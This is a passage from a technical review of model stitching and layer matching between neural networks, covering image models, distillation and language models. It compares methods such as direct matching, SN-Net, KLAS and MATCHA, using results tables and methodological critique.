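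Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that the standard version of direct matching is also at an unfair disadvantage, because it fits the map on only 100 images and doesn't update the averages stored in the networks' normalisation layers. They fitted the map on the full training set and updated those averages, as they did for the other methods.

Their own method, functional latent alignment, also matches the activations in the receiver's later layers. Write $g_{\le l}(x)$ for the receiver's own activations at layer $l$, and $h_l(x)$ for the activations at the same layer when the input comes through the stitching layer. The map minimises

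$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{p} c_l\,\frac{\lVert h_l(x)-g_{\le l}(x)\rVert_F}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert_F}\right]$$

where $j$ is the receiver layer at the connection, $p$ is the last layer before the classifier, and the weights $c_l$ are equal by default. The term for $l=j$ is direct matching. The others penalise errors that grow as they pass through the receiver. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations stops layers with large activations from dominating, and the method uses neither the labels nor the receiver's final output.

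Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested the methods on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. They joined two networks that had not been trained to resist such changes and fitted the stitching layer on adversarial examples. Task loss matching seemed to create some resistance to them but reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Direct matching and functional latent alignment behaved more steadily. Functional latent alignment usually gave a more accurate stitched network than direct matching, although direct matching often did better when an ordinary network fed the deep layers of a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

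The researchers also disagree with Balogh and Jelasity about distant layers. They conclude from their own cross-layer experiments that the similarity between distant layers is a real property of the networks, not an artefact of training on the task. If so, high accuracy between distant layers isn't always a warning sign, and low CKA between them is a weaker reason not to connect them.

Matching more layers doesn't solve the problem of networks relying on different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a ResNet-18 that had learned to rely on coloured marks to one trained on normal CIFAR-10 images. In deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver under every method, including direct matching and their own method.

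They could detect the difference by generating a second input for each training image, adjusting random noise until the source layer had nearly the same activations as for the image. They then fitted the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's response to the generated input. If the receiver relies on something the source ignores, it responds differently to the generated input and the original image, and the stitching layer works badly on ordinary images. For the source that relied on coloured marks, agreement quickly fell to chance. This check takes 200 adjustment steps per image, so it is better suited to a few chosen pairs than to a search through all of them.

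### Stitching vision foundation models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on the same images. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision foundation models, which are large image networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million images without labels, while SigLIP2 learned mainly from images paired with text. Both have 24 layers, and the researchers joined them only at same-numbered layers. The stitching layer they usually used contained a hidden layer, so it was more flexible than an affine map.

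They compared four ways to train the stitching layer. Final-feature matching makes the stitched network's last features, just before the classifier, as close as possible to the receiver's. For DINOv2 feeding SigLIP2, the accuracies on satellite images in 62 classes were:

| Training of the stitching layer | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 49.4% | 51.0% | 48.5% | 45.3% | 48.2% |
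| Final-feature matching | 51.4% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 55.7% | 54.7% |
| Task loss from a random start | 25.1% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Final-feature matching, then task loss | 51.7% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The table omits layer 6 because the paper gives two different accuracies for the last method at that layer. A linear classifier scored 53.5% on the final features of SigLIP2 alone and 46.7% on those of DINOv2 alone.

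Direct matching left only small errors at the connection, but these grew as they passed through the receiver, especially when the connection was at an early layer. Final-feature matching reduced the error in the final features and kept the error at the connection similarly low. Task loss matching from a random start did well at deep layers but very badly at layer 2, probably because the training signal had to pass back through 22 frozen layers. Starting from the result of final-feature matching instead more than doubled the accuracy at layer 2.

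The best layer to connect depends on the training method. Layer 18 was the worst position for direct matching and the best for the two-stage method. The CKA between the two original layers is the same for both methods, so a ranking based on it could not have been right for both. Someone using CKA to choose layers would first have to decide how to train the connection, then check that CKA predicts accuracy for that method.

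With the two-stage method, accuracy mostly rises with depth, so choosing a late layer would work well without any measurement. The flexible stitching layer isn't essential at late layers. A linear one reached 69.6% at layer 22, compared with 71.8% for the flexible one, but at layer 2 it reached only 26.1%, compared with 51.7%.

### Separating the connection from the added layer

A trained stitching layer can improve a network even if the second network contributes nothing. Mai and colleagues therefore inserted the same kind of layer into each network on its own and trained it in the same way. They call this the self-stitch baseline. The accuracies on the satellite images were:

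| Source and receiver | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into DINOv2 | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 into SigLIP2 | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| CLIP into CLIP | 63.1% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 into CLIP | 68.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| CLIP into DINOv2 | 65.8% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

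The measured benefit of a connection depends heavily on the baseline. SigLIP2 feeding DINOv2 at layer 22 scored 72.2%, 1.55 times the 46.7% of DINOv2 with only a linear classifier. But DINOv2 stitched to itself, which has the same added layer, reached 69.9%. The ratio against that baseline is only 1.03, so most of the apparent benefit came from adapting to the satellite images.

The remaining gain of 2.3 points is modest, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points on a test set of 1,612 images. The stitched networks also beat both baselines in most of the tests on animal species, aircraft and image segmentation. One exception was on aircraft at layer 22, where SigLIP2 feeding DINOv2 scored 91.0% and DINOv2 stitched to itself scored 91.2%.

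The order of the networks can matter more than the choice between late layers. CLIP, an older network trained on images and captions, was a good receiver for DINOv2 but a poor source for it. At layer 22, the two directions differed by 7.9 points, although their CKA score is the same. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak source discards information that even a strong receiver can't recover. Probing the source would be a natural way to check for this if the probe's labels match the task.

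A stitching layer for these models doesn't always need data from the final task. When Mai and colleagues fitted one by final-feature matching on 1.1 million general images, its accuracy at layer 22 was within a point of the task-specific version on satellite images, and equal or better on animal species. The classifier on top still needed labels, but both tasks could use the same stitching layer.

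The best depth can also depend on the available computing power. Mai and colleagues built a system for answering questions about images in which CLIP and DINOv2 share their early layers and keep separate later ones. Sharing up to layer 22 gave 45% of the improvement from running both networks in full and added 4.3% to the computation in the vision part. Sharing only up to layer 14 gave 84% and added 39%. The earlier connection worked better because it kept more of the second network's own layers.

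## Image models joined or distilled by similarity scores

Several systems use a similarity score to choose where to connect image models. Testing whether the score helps requires a control that chooses the layers differently and keeps everything else the same. Most papers on these systems don't include such a control, and the most detailed comparison, in *KLAS*, also changes which models are joined.

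### The fixed rules

The usual baseline is SN-Net, which Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) introduced in *Stitchable Neural Networks*. It turns a family of pretrained models of different sizes into many stitched networks, so that a device can trade accuracy against computation. Pan and colleagues choose the connections by three rules:

- Join only models that are neighbours in size, so Tiny connects to Small and Small to Base.
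- Use the smaller model as the source.
- Pair blocks at the same position, or at the nearest relative position if the models have different depths.

The last of these loosens the relative-depth rule slightly. When both models have 12 blocks, each block connects to its counterpart and the counterpart's immediate neighbors, which gives 34 connections. If the models process images in stages of different resolution, both ends of a connection must be in the same stage.

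Each stitching layer starts at the least-squares solution for 100 images. Training picks a random connection at every step and updates all the weights in that stitched network, including those of the original models. After 50 epochs of training with DeiT, a family of vision transformers, accuracy rose smoothly with the number of blocks taken from the larger model. A network made of half of DeiT-Small followed by half of DeiT-Base scored 81.5% on ImageNet, compared with 79.5% for DeiT-Small and 81.9% for DeiT-Base.

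Pan and colleagues tested the first rule by also allowing connections from Tiny to Base and chains through all three models. Most of the additional networks did no better than those the rule allowed. However, the same 50 epochs were shared among 732 networks instead of 71, so each got about a tenth of the training. The test also covered only DeiT.

The evidence for pairing by depth is weaker. Some networks performed poorly when blocks could connect up to three positions away from their counterparts. Pan and colleagues attribute this to less similar representations, but in that setting 16 connections also shared one stitching layer, which may have caused the poor performance.

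### Cutting networks at similar places

DeRy, from *Deep Model Reassembly* by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), cuts each network into four blocks and builds new networks from the pieces. It measures the similarity of two blocks by adding the linear CKA of their inputs to the linear CKA of their outputs. A search then moves the cuts and regroups the blocks until those in each group are as similar as possible. DeRy forms candidate networks by taking one block from each group, and ranks them with a score that needs no training.

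As a control for this system, Yang and colleagues replaced the CKA-based cuts with random ones and trained only the stitching layers and the final classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.5% with random cuts and 72.0% with CKA. When they trained 25 candidates instead of using the training-free score, accuracy was 72.2% with random cuts and 73.5% with CKA.

A gain of about 1.5 points is encouraging, but the random control was weak because it also ignored block order, so a late block of one network could come before an early block of another. CKA's advantage may therefore come from keeping blocks in roughly their original positions, which the relative-depth rule does without any measurement. Yang and colleagues report that their groups did tend to contain blocks from the same stage.

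They also replaced the third or fourth stage of a ResNet-50 with blocks from three other networks. Blocks from the same stage worked best, with at least 70% accuracy. Within each of the other networks, more similar blocks gave higher accuracy, though accuracy was not proportional to similarity. Here too, choosing by similarity or by position would have given the same blocks.

### StitchNet

*StitchNet* (Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues, 2023) cuts five ImageNet classifiers into 48 fragments and builds new networks from them one fragment at a time, without any gradient training. At each step, it computes linear CKA between the output of the network so far and the activations of a candidate fragment's original network. It multiplies a running score by this value and drops the candidate if the result is 0.5 or less.

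A pseudoinverse then gives the least-squares map between the two fragments, as in direct matching. The method multiplies this map into the next layer's weights, so the finished network has no separate stitching layer. Both CKA and the map used only 32 images.

On photographs of dogs and cats, this procedure produced 89 networks. The best was 95% accurate, compared with 85% for the best original network. The originals had not been adapted to the two classes, so fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. With only the last layer retrained, three of the originals also reached 95% after processing more than 320 images. Teerapittayanon and colleagues count only 32 images for StitchNet, but finding the best of the 89 networks also takes labelled images.

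The gains on other tasks are less certain because the test sets were small. On diseased bean leaves, with 128 test images, the best stitched network scored 84% and the best original network 79%. The five food classification tasks had about 30 test images each, and the highest of many scores on so few images can easily be several points too high.

Networks with an overall CKA score above 0.9 were accurate, but so were some with low scores. Teerapittayanon and colleagues conclude that CKA is useful for discarding bad candidates. Two features of the method make this hard to judge:

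- **Number of joins:** Because the score is a product, it falls with every imperfect join. Five joins with a CKA of 0.85 give 0.44, which is below the threshold. A score above 0.9 could simply mean that most of the network came from one original.
- **Sample size:** The formula they give for CKA doesn't correct for small samples. With 32 images, two unrelated layers of 512 independent units would score about 0.94.

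The paper suggests other ways to choose candidates, such as taking the fragments with the fewest parameters, but doesn't compare them with CKA.

### ReStNet

*ReStNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) computes CKA for every pair of layers in two networks and takes the highest-scoring pair whose stitched network is within a size limit. It uses the larger network as the source and trains only the stitching layer.

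| Source and receiver | Images | Receiver alone | Stitched networks | Source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 into VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.3–93.9% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-34 into VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 68.6–71.5% | 76.7% |
| Swin-B into DeiT-S | Textures | 70.5% | 72.0–77.7% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-S into DeiT-Ti | Pets | 91.9% | 92.5–93.9% | 93.6% |

Most of the stitched networks fall between the two originals in accuracy, and a few slightly exceed both. The best network for textures had fewer parameters than Swin-B (68 million against 87 million) but needed more computation per image (16.2 billion operations against 15.5 billion).

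Wang and colleagues report a positive correlation between CKA and accuracy across candidate connections, and conclude that CKA is a good guide to where to connect the networks. They didn't compare it with the relative-depth rule or random choice. Changing the connection also changes how many layers are kept from each network, which could affect accuracy by itself.

The results for different size limits have the same problem. A looser limit adds candidates without removing any, so the CKA of the selected pair can only stay the same or rise. A looser limit also usually allows more of the larger network to be used, so accuracy would rise along with CKA even if CKA did not predict accuracy.

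Wang and colleagues' CKA values may also be biased upward. They used the plain estimator on batches of 256 images and flattened each image's whole grid of activations into one row. With 65,536 columns, as in an early layer of a network for CIFAR images, unrelated layers of independent units would score above 0.99. Averaging five batches, as they did, doesn't remove this bias.

CKA can't determine which network should feed the other, and their test showed that the direction matters. Four stitched networks scored between 92.5% and 95.1% on CIFAR-10 when ResNet-34 fed VGG11, but between 83.2% and 92.3% when VGG11 fed ResNet-34, so none in the second direction was appreciably better than VGG11 alone. Pan and colleagues found the opposite for DeiT, where starting with the smaller model gave better and more stable results. Pan and colleagues updated all the weights, which lets a weak source adapt,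 whereas a frozen source can't recover information that it discards. This may explain the disagreement, though the architectures also differed.

Wang and colleagues also joined ResNet-18 to the transformer Swin-Tiny and got 99.7% accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet on which Swin-Tiny alone scored 99.5%. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) shows that very different layers can also connect if the adapter between them is flexible enough. It used nonlinear adapters to feed the lower layers of a ResNet-50 into the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, and accuracy on the full ImageNet test was close to that of the original networks. With adapters like these, a low linear CKA is a weaker reason to reject a pair of layers.

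### How KLAS scores a connection

*KLAS* replaces CKA with a comparison of probe predictions. Sanyal and colleagues place a linear probe after every block of every model and train it to predict the task's classes. They run each batch of images through the model once and reuse the activations for all its probes. Training all 24 probes of Swin-B took a quarter of a GPU-day.

For each image, the source's probe and the receiver's probe each give a list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list $p$ is from another list $q$:

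$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the lists are identical. Let $P_i^f$ be the predictions of the probe after source block $i$, let $P_j^g$ be those after receiver block $j$, and write $\Theta$ for the average divergence over a validation set. The score of a connection is

$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\Theta(P_i^f,\,P_j^g)}{\Theta(P_j^g,\,P_{j+1}^g)}$$

and lower is better. The numerator measures how much the two layers disagree about the classes. The denominator measures how much the receiver's next block changes the predictions, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that the block can absorb a mismatch.

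Suppose a source layer has a divergence of 0.2 from receiver layer 5 and 0.3 from layer 8. If block 6 changes the receiver's predictions by 0.1 and block 9 changes them by 0.3, the scores are 2 and 1. KLAS selects layer 8, although layer 5 diverges less from the source layer.

The division also helps with early layers. Their probes predict little, so they all give nearly uniform probabilities, and the divergence between two early layers is small even if the layers have little else in common. The next block usually changes these predictions only slightly, so the denominator is small too.

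But a block that changes its usual input a lot won't necessarily correct an unusual one, and might amplify the error. The denominator measures only what the block does to the receiver's own activations.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Choose which models to join by comparing their final predictions. The pair with the lowest divergence is the most compatible.
2. Sort the possible connections by the computation that the stitched network would need, and divide them into groups, called buckets. For Swin there were 20.
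3. In each bucket, keep the connection with the lowest $\Gamma$ and any others within 5% of it, then train the selected networks together with SN-Net's settings.

The buckets ensure that the selected networks cover the full range of compute requirements. Without them, the best-scoring networks might all need similar amounts of compute. Sanyal and colleagues tried taking the connections with the lowest divergence, which did worse than SN-Net on both DeiT and Swin. That version dropped both the buckets and the denominator, so the result doesn't show which matters more.

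### The comparison on Swin models

Swin is a family of vision transformers that work in stages. Sanyal and colleagues found that joining Swin-Tiny directly to Swin-Base gave up to 0.9 points more accuracy than SN-Net's route through Swin-Small, at equal computation. They then checked how many of these connections each selection method would recover. They also trained the networks each method selected and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against computation.

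| Selection method | Reference connections recovered | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 5.5% | 0.812 |
| Squared difference between activations | 27.8% | 0.756 |
| Loss of the source's probe | 22.2% | 0.802 |
| Leftover error of direct matching | 33.3% | 0.764 |
| SN-Net's fixed rules | 61.1% | 0.835 |
| KLAS | 88.9% | 0.895 |

The percentages are all consistent with a reference set of 18 connections, of which CKA found one and KLAS found 16. Sanyal and colleagues built this set by applying SN-Net's depth rule to Tiny and Base, rather than by choosing the 18 most accurate connections. The first column therefore measures how closely each method agrees with that rule.

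The second column is more useful, and the two columns rank the methods differently. CKA recovered far fewer reference connections than direct matching, but the networks it selected had a larger area (0.812 against 0.764). The number of reference connections recovered is therefore a poor measure of the selected networks' quality.

For direct matching, Sanyal and colleagues ranked pairs of layers by the map's raw leftover error, which is small for any receiver layer with small activations, even if the map explains little of the activations' variance. They didn't rank pairs by $R^2$ or by the accuracy of the directly matched networks, so the poor result doesn't mean that fitting and testing stitched networks is a bad way to choose layers.

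The probe's loss in the third row depends only on the source layer, so every receiver layer gets the same score. KLAS uses probes on both sides, which is probably part of why it does better.

The areas make the practical difference look larger than it is. An area of 0.895 implies some rescaling, because the networks that KLAS selected averaged 83.8% accuracy. The largest accuracy gain over SN-Net at equal computation was 1.21 percentage points.

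### How much of the gain comes from choosing layers

KLAS differs from SN-Net in which models it joins as well as in which layers it connects. When Sanyal and colleagues had KLAS use the same Swin models as SN-Net, the area was 0.842, compared with 0.835 for the fixed rules. This gain was only 0.007, compared with 0.060 for the full method, so most of the improvement came from joining Tiny directly to Base.

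With the models held fixed, KLAS and SN-Net also chose many of the same connections. Each chose 38 for Swin, 28 of which were shared. For DeiT, 40 of KLAS's 66 connections were also among SN-Net's 68, and the area rose from 0.731 with SN-Net to 0.743 with KLAS. These comparisons isolate the choice of layers and show that KLAS has a small advantage over SN-Net's rule, which needs no probes.

The evidence for using similarity to choose models is promising but covers only two families. In Swin, the final predictions of Tiny and Base were the most similar, and that pair worked best. In DeiT, the predictions of Tiny and Base were the least similar, and SN-Net's neighbouring pairs worked better. Each family has only three possible pairs, so the match between similarity and performance could be partly luck.

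KLAS also did better than fixed rules outside image classification:

- In image segmentation, it beat SN-Net by 0.1 to 0.9 points at three levels of computation.
- With two Llama language models, it beat the layer-count rule of *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023), which extends SN-Net. Its answers scored 0.593 and 0.645 for word overlap with reference answers, against 0.576 and 0.631.

The results of joining ResNet-18 to Swin-B were less convincing. The most accurate of three stitched networks scored 84.7% and needed 17.1 billion operations per image, compared with 15.4 billion for Swin-B alone. If a stitched network can't be more accurate than its receiver, as Sanyal and colleagues assume, this one would have no advantage over Swin-B. However, ReStNet's results on textures show that the assumption isn't always true.

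### Predicting the loss of accuracy

Sanyal and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted the drop in accuracy from the receiver to the stitched network, again on Swin:

| Score | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| KLAS score | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| KLAS score, probes trained on shuffled labels | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Squared difference between activations | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Linear CKA | 0.28 | 0.21 |
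| Linear CKA within each class, averaged | 0.51 | 0.46 |

This is direct evidence that CKA only weakly ranks connections at different depths. The KLAS score ranks them much better, and it loses most of its predictive value when its probes are trained on meaningless labels.

The 0.84 correlation is hard to interpret because it doesn't control for the amount of computation. In SN-Net, accuracy rises smoothly with the share of blocks from the larger model, so the amount of computation would probably predict accuracy well too. KLAS chooses among networks that use similar amounts of computation, so the relevant figure would be the correlation within each compute bucket.

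Computing CKA separately within each class roughly doubled its correlations. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to the added label information. But centring within a class removes the differences between classes, so this version of CKA compares only how the two layers arrange images of the same class. A probe measures how well the classes separate, so the two measures could complement each other.

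They misdescribe two earlier studies. They write that Csiszárik and colleagues found no correlation between CKA and accuracy across combinations of blocks, but that study joined only same-numbered layers. They also write that Balogh and Jelasity recommend task loss matching, but Balogh and Jelasity argue for direct matching.

### Using depth and similarity together

A system doesn't have to choose between CKA and depth. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) merges networks of different depths by first computing linear CKA for every pair of layers. It then looks for the path through the CKA map with the highest total, from the two inputs to the two last hidden layers. The path can never go backwards, and a step that advances in only one network costs

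$$\gamma\left|\frac{i}{L_A}-\frac{j}{L_B}\right|$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the depths of the networks and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. CKA can thus move a match away from equal relative depth, but only if the gain in similarity outweighs the cost. In a flat region of the map, where CKA differences are mostly noise, the penalty keeps the match close to the relative-depth rule.

*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) stitches separately trained models into ensembles and scores pairs of layers without using activations. The basic score is 1 minus a multiple of the squared difference in the layers' relative depth, and pairs for which no suitable stitching layer exists are ruled out. An adjustment for the number of connections into and out of each layer helps match networks with parallel branches.

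### Layer choice in distillation

Yu and colleagues found, in experiments on six language tasks, that layer choice matters little in distillation. Four were classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two involved writing text. The student models had three layers, or three in each half for the writing tasks.

Yu and colleagues compared four ways of matching the student's layers to the teacher's:

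- evenly spaced teacher layers in order, which is the relative-depth rule
- the same teacher layers in reverse order
- the same teacher layers in random order, averaged over five random seeds
- the teacher's middle layer for every student layer

As a control, they also trained students only to imitate the teacher's output. They repeated everything with two kinds of starting weights, random ones and ones copied from the teacher. The table gives accuracy for MNLI, the sentence-pair task, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, for translation from English to Romanian and for DART, which turns data into sentences:

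| Matching | MNLI, random start | MNLI, copied weights | Translation, random start | Translation, copied weights | DART, random start | DART, copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 46.3 |
| Evenly spaced | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 33.1 | 48.5 |
| Random order | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 32.7 | 48.2 |
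| Middle layer only | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 33.9 | 47.1 |

When the student was randomly initialised, matching layers in reverse order still raised MNLI accuracy by six points and more than doubled the translation score. On DART, however, every kind of matching made a randomly initialised student worse, and Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

They explain the small differences by angles. Let $s$ be a student layer's activation vector and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of two teacher layers. Matching the student to $t_1$ moves $s$ a small step $\eta(t_1-s)$, which changes its squared distance to $t_2$ by

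$$-2\eta\,(t_1-s)^{\top}(t_2-s) + \eta^2\lVert t_1-s\rVert^2$$

For a small enough $\eta$, this is negative whenever the angle at $s$ between the two teacher vectors is acute. Pulling the student towards one layer then also brings it closer to the other. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on MNLI and translation and found that most were acute.

Acute angles don't show that the teacher's layers contain the same information. If the student is much further from both teacher layers than those layers are from each other, the angle is small whatever they encode. The explanation also doesn't apply to stitching with frozen networks, where the source's activations are fixed.

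The choice matters more when students start with copied weights, which is the more practical method. Evenly spaced matching was then the best of the four on five of the six tasks, compared with one of six after a random start. In translation, only evenly spaced matching beat no matching. The same was true of six-layer students, which gained 1.4 points on MNLI from evenly spaced matching but at most 0.2 from the others. These differences favour the relative-depth rule. They are small, but so is the total benefit of matching. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether choosing layers by CKA would do better.

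*With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) connects image and text models at the pair of layers that agree most about which examples are nearest neighbours. The ranking of layer pairs was stable across 100 random samples of the data. With little training data, however, aligning the most similar layers made only a minor difference to performance.

### No direct test of probes followed by CKA

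No published study of image models appears to have tested the shortlisting procedure, which uses probes to select source layers and then CKA to select the receiver layer. *BioX-Bridge* combines the two scores in this way, but for biosignals. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) instead uses both scores to describe how layers change during training, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* uses them to find redundant layers.

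The closest evidence is the Swin comparison, which tested probing and CKA separately. Selecting layers by the source probe's loss gave an area of 0.802 and selecting by CKA gave 0.812, both below the 0.835 of the fixed rules. Combining them could still work better than using either alone, since probing can rule out a source layer that CKA scores too highly. A fair test would join the same two models under the same training and compute budget, and compare the combined procedure with each score alone, the relative-depth rule and the accuracy of directly matched networks.

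## Layer matching between language models

A probe built for one language model (the receiver) can work on another (the source) if we map the source's activations into the receiver's activation space. For each receiver layer, we have to choose which source layer or layers to map from. The receiver's later layers never run in this setting, so findings about layer choice are only indirect evidence about stitched networks.

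### Learning which layers correspond

MATCHA, the method of Sudakov and colleagues, learns the layer correspondence together with the conversion from one activation space to the other. For each prompt, it takes the source's activations at the final token and stacks them into a matrix $H$ with one row per layer. It then computes a layer map

$$\alpha(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(HW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

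where $Q$ has one learned row of $d$ numbers for each receiver layer, and the learned matrix $W_K$ turns each source layer's activations into a row of the same length. The dot product of two such rows scores a pair of layers. The softmax turns each receiver layer's scores into weights that add up to 1 over the source layers.

The product $\alpha(H)H$ contains one blend of source layers for each receiver layer. A feature map, the same for all layers, converts each blend $z$ into receiver activations:

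$$F(z) = zW + \mathrm{FF}(zW)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix and $\mathrm{FF}$ is a small two-layer network. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the receiver's real activations on the same prompt, after rescaling each layer so that layers with large activations don't dominate.

Sudakov and colleagues used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. Each model can be the source or the receiver, which gives 42 ordered pairs. They trained on prompts from a set of about 1,000 and tested on 300 others.

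### Depth is a strong baseline

One test compares the receiver's real activations for a prompt with the mapped activations for all the test prompts and finds the nearest match. Precision is how often the nearest match comes from the same prompt. Guessing would succeed about once in 300 tries.

| Method | Equal depth | Deeper source | Shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
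| Relative depth, shared feature map | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Last layers of the source, shared feature map | 0.915 | 0.874 | – |
| CKA weights, shared feature map | 0.457 | 0.561 | 0.464 |
| Relative depth, separate linear maps | 0.395 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
| Optimal transport | 0.343 | 0.434 | 0.401 |

The paper labels these groups by model size, but it sorts the pairs by number of layers. The three models in the equal-depth group have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but all have 28 layers, so the relative-depth rule pairs each layer with the layer of the same number.

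With the shared feature map, the relative-depth rule comes within about 0.05 of MATCHA in the first two groups. The gap is twice as large when the source has fewer layers than the receiver. MATCHA's advantage also tends to be larger when the two models come from different families. From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-3B, for example, precision was 0.731 with relative depth and 0.937 with MATCHA. A measured score has the most room to improve on relative depth in pairs like this, but the CKA version reached only 0.279.

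The feature map can matter more than the choice of layers. Two rows of the table use the same relative-depth pairing, yet precision in the equal-depth group is 0.917 with one shared feature map and 0.395 with a separate linear map for each pair of layers. The separate maps probably overfit, because each has only about 1,000 training prompts for at least 1,536 units, while the shared map is trained on every layer's activations.

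### The CKA map blends every source layer

The CKA baseline keeps MATCHA's feature map but replaces the learned weights with fixed ones. Sudakov and colleagues compute CKA for every pair of layers, then apply a softmax over the source layers to get the weights for each receiver layer. Each receiver layer therefore gets a blend of all the source layers rather than only the most similar one.

The blend is also nearly even if the softmax uses the CKA scores directly. CKA can't exceed 1, so with 28 source layers the largest possible weight is

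$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 27e^0} \approx 0.09$$

This requires one layer with a CKA of 1 and 27 layers with a CKA of 0. If the most similar layer scores 0.9 and the others score 0.5, it gets about 5% of the weight and each of the others gets about 3.5%. MATCHA's own scores have no upper limit, so its softmax can put most of the weight on a few layers.

When the weights are this even, every receiver layer gets nearly the same blend. The shared feature map then produces nearly the same output for all of them, although the receiver's real layers differ. This would lower precision even if CKA had identified the best source layer every time.

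The low precision is therefore evidence against this way of using CKA, but only weak evidence about connecting the pair with the highest score. A direct test would connect each receiver layer only to its highest-CKA source layer, train the same feature map, and compare the result with matching by relative depth. Sharpening the softmax would also test CKA more fairly.

The baseline in such a test would still be hard to beat, because the relative-depth rule already does well without any measurement. KLAS beat a layer-count rule on two Llama models, but it did not use CKA.

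### Moving a probe that detects wrong answers

Sudakov and colleagues also tested a practical use of the maps. They trained a linear probe on each receiver layer to predict whether the model's answer to a trivia question was correct, and chose the best layer on validation data. They then applied that layer's probe to mapped source activations. The results below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

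| Method | Equal depth | Deeper source | Shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth, shared feature map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Last layers of the source, shared feature map | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| CKA weights, shared feature map | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Relative depth, separate linear maps | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

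The differences are smaller than for retrieval. With a deeper source, MATCHA's lead over relative depth is 0.004, which is less than the variation between its training runs. Its lead also depends on the pair of models. When the comparison includes variants of MATCHA, the full method has the best AUC for 9 of the 42 pairs, a variant without the small two-layer network for 11, and the CKA version for none.

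Good retrieval doesn't guarantee good probe transfer. Optimal transport, which matches the two models' units and layers to minimize the total mismatch, had lower retrieval precision than the CKA version but a much higher probe AUC. A linear probe uses a single direction, so it can still work when a map preserves that direction but gets most of the others wrong.

In a second version of the test, the researchers chose the receiver layer again after mapping, by comparing all the receiver's probes on mapped validation data. With Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, MATCHA's best probes were at layers 16 to 19 for all six sources, and relative depth's were at layers 14 to 18. With the CKA weights, four of the six best probes were at layer 5 or earlier. We might expect this if the CKA map produces similar outputs for every receiver layer, because the choice of probe then depends little on the layer it came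 from.

### Each receiver layer draws on a band of source layers

MATCHA's learned weights mostly follow the relative-depth rule, but they spread over several neighbouring source layers. Deeper receiver layers generally draw on deeper source layers. When the models differ in depth, the weights deviate from equal relative depth near the middle of the network. The pattern is less clear in maps involving Gemma, which also gave worse results.

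Blending can help when the matching depth falls between two source layers. For layer 10 of a 28-layer receiver and a 16-layer source, the relative-depth rule gives 5.7, which the baseline rounds down to 5. Let $x_5$ and $x_6$ be the source's residual stream after blocks 5 and 6, and let $r_6$ be what block 6 adds. Leaving the rescaling of each layer aside,

$$0.3\,x_5 + 0.7\,x_6 = x_5 + 0.7\,r_6$$

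The blend contains 70% of block 6's contribution, so it acts like a layer between the two. This can't be the whole explanation, because MATCHA also beats relative depth when both models have 28 layers and no rounding is necessary.

The weights don't show how much each layer in the band contributes, because neighbouring layers have such similar activations that quite different weights can produce almost the same blend.

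To test whether the band matters, Sudakov and colleagues kept only the most heavily weighted source layers for each receiver layer. Retrieval was much worse with a single layer, and the full map did better than every shortened version. But the feature map was trained on full blends, so unless they retrained it for each shortened version, it received inputs unlike its training data. The relative-depth baseline, whose feature map was trained on single layers, shows that one source layer can be enough for high precision.

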